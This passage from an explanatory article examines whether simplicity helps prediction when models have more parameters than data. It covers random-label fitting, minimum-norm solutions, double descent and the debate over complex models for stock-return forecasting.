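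With this definition, the second razor is a theorem for such problems. If two methods have the same expected training error, the one with fewer degrees of freedom has the lower expected error. But the definition makes simplicity a property of the whole fitting procedure, and having few degrees of freedom means little more than that the procedure doesn't fit noise. Someone who has two finished models but not the programs that produced them can't tell which is simpler in this sense.

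## Models with more parameters than data

Domingos's second razor concerns two models with the same training error. A network with more adjustable numbers than training cases can usually bring that error to zero, and so can a network ten times its size. The razor then favours the smaller network, but in practice the larger one often predicts better. Statisticians call an exact fit, noise included, interpolation. (The pretrained tabular models are a different case, because nobody adjusts their weights to the user's table.)

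### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced the label on each of the 50,000 training pictures with one drawn at random. A network with about 1.6 million weights still fitted all of the random labels, but it was right about 10% of the time on new pictures, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network again fitted all of them, and it was right about 86% of the time on new pictures.

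Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain why this troubled theorists. A small class of models can't fit 50,000 random labels, so the experiment showed that the class training can reach is large. Before that, one could say that training reaches only a small part of the models a large network can represent, and that the usual theory applies to that part.

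Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common forms of regularisation: training on altered copies of the pictures, penalising large weights, and disabling random parts of the network during training. The network's accuracy on new pictures was about 89% with some of these on and 86% with none, so regularisation helped a little but can't be the main reason the network predicted well.

### Why a bound on the gap is no help

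The guarantees for small classes limit the gap between training error and out-of-sample error. Sterkenburg and colleagues show in one line why such a limit can't work for a model that fits noisy data exactly. Let *q* be the irreducible error. The model's training error is zero, so

gap = out-of-sample error − 0 ≥ q

Suppose the irreducible error on the lender's loans is 12%. A model that fits every past loan exactly then has a gap of at least 12 points, whether there are 1,000 loans or a billion. The margins for small classes shrink towards zero as the number of loans grows, so none of them can apply to this model.

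Sterkenburg and colleagues call such bounds vacuous. The argument for this needs random labels as well as noise, since a guarantee that the error is at most 13% would still be useful to the lender. The classical margin depends only on the class and the number of cases, so it has to hold for any source of labels, including random ones. On random labels, the CIFAR-10 network had a training error of zero and an out-of-sample error of 90%, so the margin must be at least 90 percentage points wide. For the network trained on true labels, it therefore guarantees only an error of 90% or less, which guessing also achieves.

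None of this contradicts the theory, since a model can predict well without a guarantee.

### Which exact fit the training picks

When a model has more weights than cases, infinitely many combinations of weights fit the data exactly but give different predictions for new cases. The training method picks one of them. For example, a formula might have two weights and a single training case with predictor values 3 and 4 and outcome 10. The weights 2 and 1 fit it, since 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. So do 0 and 2.5, and 1.2 and 1.6. Of all the pairs that fit, the last has the smallest sum of squares, 4, and is called the minimum-norm solution.

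Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, finds this solution for linear formulas if the weights start at zero. It repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the training error. In the example, each step changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 4, because each weight affects the output in proportion to the value it multiplies. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in that ratio, and the only exact fit with that ratio is 1.2 and 1.6. Theorists call this kind of preference an implicit inductive bias, because it comes from the training method and nobody designed it.

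Adding predictors gives a model more weights, but it can make the smallest solution smaller, as measured by the sum of the squared weights. If the training case also has a third predictor with the value 5, the minimum-norm weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and their squares add up to 2 instead of 4.

A model that memorises every case can still predict sensibly. Suppose the lender wants to predict the profit on a loan and ignores the four facts. The model has one shared weight *a* for all loans, plus a private weight *c* for each of the 1,000 past loans. Each private weight multiplies a tag that equals *t* for its own loan and 0 for every other loan, so the predicted profit on a past loan is *a* + *tc*. Any value of *a* allows an exact fit, because the private weights can make up the difference between *a* and each loan's actual profit *y*. The sum of squared weights is then

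a² + sum of (y − a)²/t²

and it is smallest when

a = (sum of the profits) / (1,000 + t²)

If the loans earned £500 on average and *t* is 1, then *a* is £499.50. A new loan has no trained private weight, so the model predicts £499.50 for it. The model has 1,001 weights and a training error of zero, yet it predicts new loans about as well as the average alone would.

Multiplying the sum of squared weights by *t*² gives the quantity that ridge regression minimises, with a penalty of *t*². So although the model fits the training data perfectly, it predicts new loans exactly as a regularised model would. The private weights absorb the noise and have no effect on new cases. Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin found a similar division in more realistic linear models. In 2021 they described the fitted function as the sum of a simple part that is useful for prediction and a "spiky"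 part that memorises the training data.

The result depends on *t*, however. If the lender writes the tags as 100 instead of 1, the model can still make exactly the same predictions, but the minimum-norm solution now has an *a* of about £45. This change of units turns a good prediction into a very bad one.

### Error that falls twice

Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues named the pattern double descent in 2019. They measured the out-of-sample error of neural networks, trees and combined models as the models grew. The error first fell and then rose, as the trade-off between bias and variance predicts. It peaked near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit the training data exactly. Beyond that it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. A year later, Marco Loog and colleagues pointed out that researchers had seen such curves decades earlier.

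The earlier variance calculations used 30 cases and noise with a variance of 1, and the error reached 29 with 28 coefficients. The table continues past 30 coefficients, using the minimum-norm solution when there is more than one exact fit. In the middle column, a hidden signal with a variance of 1 drives the outcome, and each predictor is that signal plus its own noise, also with a variance of 1. In the right-hand column, the outcome is pure noise, unrelated to the predictors.

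| Predictors | Out-of-sample error, predictors share a signal | Out-of-sample error, useless predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| 28 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| 40 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 3,000 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

When the predictors share a signal, the best small model uses four of them and has an error of 1.39. The model with all 3,000 has an error of 1.04, close to the irreducible error of 1, because the minimum-norm solution spreads the weight over all the predictors and their separate noise cancels. A modeller who knew the structure could also get 1.04 by averaging the predictors and fitting a single weight to the average. The minimum-norm solution gives roughly the same answer without requiring the modeller to know the structure.

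With useless predictors, the error follows almost the same curve, although there is nothing to learn. For more than 31 predictors it is

1 + n/(p − n − 1)

where *n* is the number of cases and *p* the number of predictors. As *p* grows, the weights shrink and the predictions approach zero, which is the right answer here. The error falls towards 1.00, the error of ignoring the predictors, and never gets below it. So a second descent is not in itself evidence that a model has learned anything.

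Dubova and colleagues illustrate double descent with polynomials fitted to points from a cubic curve. The straight line and the polynomial of degree 20 predict badly. The polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well, although only the degree 3 polynomial has the same form as the true curve.

### Counting effective parameters

Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argued in *A U-turn on double descent* (2023) that for older methods the second descent comes from what researchers plotted on the horizontal axis. In Belkin's tree experiments, the researchers first added parameters by giving a single tree more leaves, and then by averaging more trees. More leaves make a model more flexible, whereas averaging more trees makes its predictions steadier. The plot therefore joins two different curves, and the second descent begins where the researchers switched from adding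 leaves to adding trees.

Curth and colleagues then counted effective parameters, much as Elder did for bagged trees, but on new cases. Each of these methods predicts with a weighted sum of the training outcomes. To get the effective number, they squared the weights for each prediction, added them up, averaged the totals over new cases and multiplied by the number of training cases. The lender's model with private weights has 1,001 parameters. Its effective number is 1,000 on past loans, because each prediction copies one outcome, and almost exactly 1 on new loans, because each prediction is nearly the plain average. When Curth and colleagues plotted the curves against the effective number, they returned to the classical shape.

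In the example with useless predictors, the model with four predictors has 4.8 effective parameters on new cases, the one with 28 has 840, and the one with 3,000 has 0.3. Measured this way, more complexity always means more error. But the count is the variance multiplied by a constant, so it has to rise with error in an example where variance is the only avoidable error. Like Elder's measure, it describes the fitting procedure rather than the finished model. Sterkenburg and colleagues also note that the analysis doesn't cover deep networks.

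### A razor inside the network

Other researchers think that neural networks have a built-in preference for simple functions. In a 2025 article, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and two colleagues studied networks that classify strings of yes-or-no inputs, where one can ask which rule a network follows when its weights are random.

Most of the lender's 65,536 rules are complicated, so a rule drawn evenly from the list would almost certainly be complicated too. A network with random weights produces simple rules far more often than an even draw would. In Mingard and colleagues' analysis, the probability of a rule falls with its description length about as fast as the number of rules of that length rises, so complicated rules don't dominate even though there are more of them. The researchers credit the success of deep networks to this preference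 for simple rules combined with data that have a simple structure.

Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different*, also from 2025, explains how a model can fit its training data exactly and still predict well. This takes a flexible class of models, a training objective that requires a close fit, and a preference for the simpler of the models that fit. None of these is specific to neural networks. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had earlier reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, a much older method with a strong preference for smooth functions.

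Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training methods have such preferences, but they object to inferring that an algorithm predicts well from the fact that it prefers simple models. The classical theorems connect good prediction with the simplicity of a class of models. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of one fitted model, meaning a property such as small weights, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property to good prediction. In their view, calling these properties simplicity makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

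The lender's private weights illustrate the objection. The smallest weights gave £499.50 or £45 depending on how the lender wrote the tags, so "prefer small weights" is good advice only after someone has chosen suitable units. Similarly, description length depends on the language used to write the description.

Some results look like exceptions. Certain bounds on error on new data use the size of a trained network's weights, but they treat the network as a member of the class of all networks with weights that small, and they are usually too loose to be useful when the network fits its training data exactly. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds in 2022 by compressing trained networks. Those bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data also have short descriptions in a code chosen in advance. Real data often meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee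 that they will.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. One could assume that the world is simple, but they find this hard to believe in general, and it is an odd explanation for the success of learning when that success is the main evidence for it. Scientists might also produce data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Or the assumption could be about only some kinds of data. For example, the philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have statistical regularities, such as similar structure at different scales, which deep networks are well suited to exploit.

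Some evidence supports the local view. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2025 that the usual preference of networks for simple functions suits image classification but works less well for tabular data. This may partly explain why boosted trees beat ordinary neural networks on tabular data for so long. If so, the networks' version of Ockham's razor is an assumption that fits some kinds of data, much like the lender's reasons for trying one-fact rules first.

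### Twelve thousand predictors and twelve months of returns

The sharpest practical dispute about these ideas concerns the stock market. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. They proved theorems to this effect and tested them on the US market with monthly data from 1926 to 2020. Their most extreme model works like this:

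1. Take 15 standard predictors of next month's return, such as the dividend yield, inflation and last month's return.
2. Add them up with random weights and take the sine or cosine of the result. This gives one artificial predictor. Repeat until there are 12,000.
3. Fit the returns of the last 12 months to all 12,000, either exactly, with the minimum-norm solution, or with a ridge penalty.
4. Forecast the next month's return and invest in the market in proportion to the forecast. Then move forward a month and start again.

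The results followed the double-descent pattern. The strategy's returns were very volatile with about 12 artificial predictors and became less so with more. With 12,000, the Sharpe ratio was about 0.4 a year. The strategy's alpha, the average return that holding the market doesn't explain, had a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.9, and anything above about 2 usually counts as significant. In a later talk, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2025) explain that, as in the example with a third predictor, more predictors mean more exact fits to choose from, so the smallest one is smaller. They advise using as many predictors as one can compute.

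In an earlier talk, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou also draw a lesson about the razor, under the heading "Occam's Blunder?". They argue that a small model is preferable only if it has the correct form, and that no model ever does. The false two-coefficient formula that beat the true one with 30 cases contradicts the first claim.

Critics doubted that anyone could learn 12,000 weights from 12 months of data. Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random draws of the artificial predictors, which no investor could have earned. In 2025, Daniel Buncic added an intercept (a constant that lets the model forecast the average return) and changed how the scores are combined, according to the seminar slides *Virtue of Complexity* (2025). With both changes, simpler models had the higher Sharpe ratio.

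How the scores are combined matters because a model with few artificial predictors depends heavily on which ones it happens to draw. Scoring each draw separately and averaging the scores makes small models look bad. Averaging the forecasts before scoring them cancels much of the randomness. Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging many small models produces one complex model, so Buncic's result still shows that complexity helps. They are right if complexity means the number of components, but the average forecast varies less than the individual ones, as in a random forest. They say they left out the intercept to keep the model from simply learning momentum, the known tendency of recent gains to continue.

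In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) examined how the complex model uses its 12 months of data. Any such model that fits its data exactly forecasts with a weighted sum of the 12 past returns. A past month gets more weight if its predictors resemble today's. Predictors such as dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the most similar month is nearly always the latest one, and recent returns get the most weight. When the predictors are volatile, no past month closely resembles the present, so all the weights shrink. The result is a momentum strategy that invests less in turbulent times, whatever the returns in the training data look like.

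Nagel then wrote that strategy down directly. The latest month gets a weight of 12/78, the one before 11/78, down to 1/78, and the total is divided by the average variance of the 15 predictors. This rule's alpha had a t-statistic of 3.68, against 2.42 for the complex model in Nagel's version of the test. After Nagel controlled for the simple rule's returns, the complex model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic dropped to 0.95.

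In a further test, Nagel checked whether the complex model had learned from the data that momentum is profitable. When he altered the returns so that gains tended to reverse, the model still followed a momentum strategy and had a negative alpha. He also replaced the predictors with artificial ones that were just as persistent as the real ones but lacked most of their connection with returns, and the model did nearly as well. Almost all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

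Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compared the model with an even simpler forecast, the average return over the last 12 months. They gave the complex model an intercept. The table shows the annual Sharpe ratios.

| Period | Holding the market | 12-month average | 12,000 predictors, exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
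| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The complex model's squared error was about 1% higher than that of the 12-month average. When Guo and colleagues set the ridge penalty by cross-validation, the result was the largest available value in 48% of months, which amounts to ignoring the predictors. They also shuffled blocks of the predictors in time so that the predictors no longer matched the returns, and about two-thirds of the shuffled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one. As with the useless predictors in the earlier table, the error fell as the model grew because the model was shrinking towards the forecast that ignores the predictors. They attribute the success of the version without an intercept to its artificial predictors, which were not centred on zero and so allowed it to pick up the average return.

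Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, respond that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on their theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, and stress that a small sample limits what any model can learn. Kelly and colleagues had also reported the same rise in Sharpe ratio with model size for international shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. But Kılıç (2025) got discouraging results for advocates of complexity in *Virtue or Mirage?*, a Federal Reserve working paper on exchange rates.

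The critics are more convincing about 12-month windows. A one-line rule explains most of the profit, and the tests with altered data show that the model would have traded the same way if momentum had lost money. But the critics haven't shown that large models fail when they have more data to learn from. Nagel thinks a short history may matter less for a model that compares thousands of individual shares, since it can learn from many at once.

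The choice among exact fits matters in finance too. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares two of them, the minimum-norm solution and the one that minimises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most weights to zero. (For the training case with values 3 and 4, the second would pick the weights 0 and 2.5.) With 180 months of returns and 1,000 artificial predictors per month, the minimum-norm solution had the better Sharpe ratio, but with still more predictors the sparse solution overtook it. Neither is simpler in every sense, since the minimum-norm solution has a smaller sum of squared weights and the sparse solution has fewer nonzero weights.

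### When complexity is needed

Dubova and colleagues conclude that parsimony is useful in some circumstances and harmful in others, and that scientists should stop treating it as a virtue in its own right. They argue that its value for prediction depends on whether the simplifying assumptions are reliable. Most untested drugs do nothing, so assuming that a new one has no effect usually leads to better predictions. Aspirin affects the body in several ways, so a model that allows for several side effects may predict better than one that assumes none.

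Leaving out a factor is most dangerous when it affects the outcome and the modeller doesn't know that it does. Many psychological models ignore where, when and on whom researchers ran the experiment, although those details often change the result. Dubova and colleagues also cite a study of LEGO prices in which sets for older children looked more expensive, less expensive or no different, depending on whether the model included the number and weight of the pieces.

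Dubova and her coauthors don't accept that small or noisy datasets always call for a simple model. One reason is double descent. Another is that researchers can combine many models instead of choosing one. Climate scientists average dozens of models from different laboratories, and the combination predicts better even though some of the models contradict each other. Dubova told the Santa Fe Institute that scientists use them all because each one captures some aspect of the world.

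The fitting procedure can restrain a model as effectively as a small number of parameters, so Dubova and colleagues suggest judging the simplicity of the whole modelling process, not only that of the finished formula. They leave open how well very large models predict in entirely new settings, where Hand expected simple methods to hold up best.

Scientists are taught to start with a simple model and add to it when necessary to explain the data. Dubova and colleagues' most practical proposal is to do the reverse when little is known about a subject, starting with a complex model, which imposes fewer assumptions, and then compressing it into a simple one. A simple model fitted to a complex model's predictions can be about as accurate as the complex one, and often more accurate than the same simple model fitted directly to the data. Psychologists did something similar when they fitted a large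 machine-learning model to about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, then used it to find what their simpler theory of moral judgement was missing.
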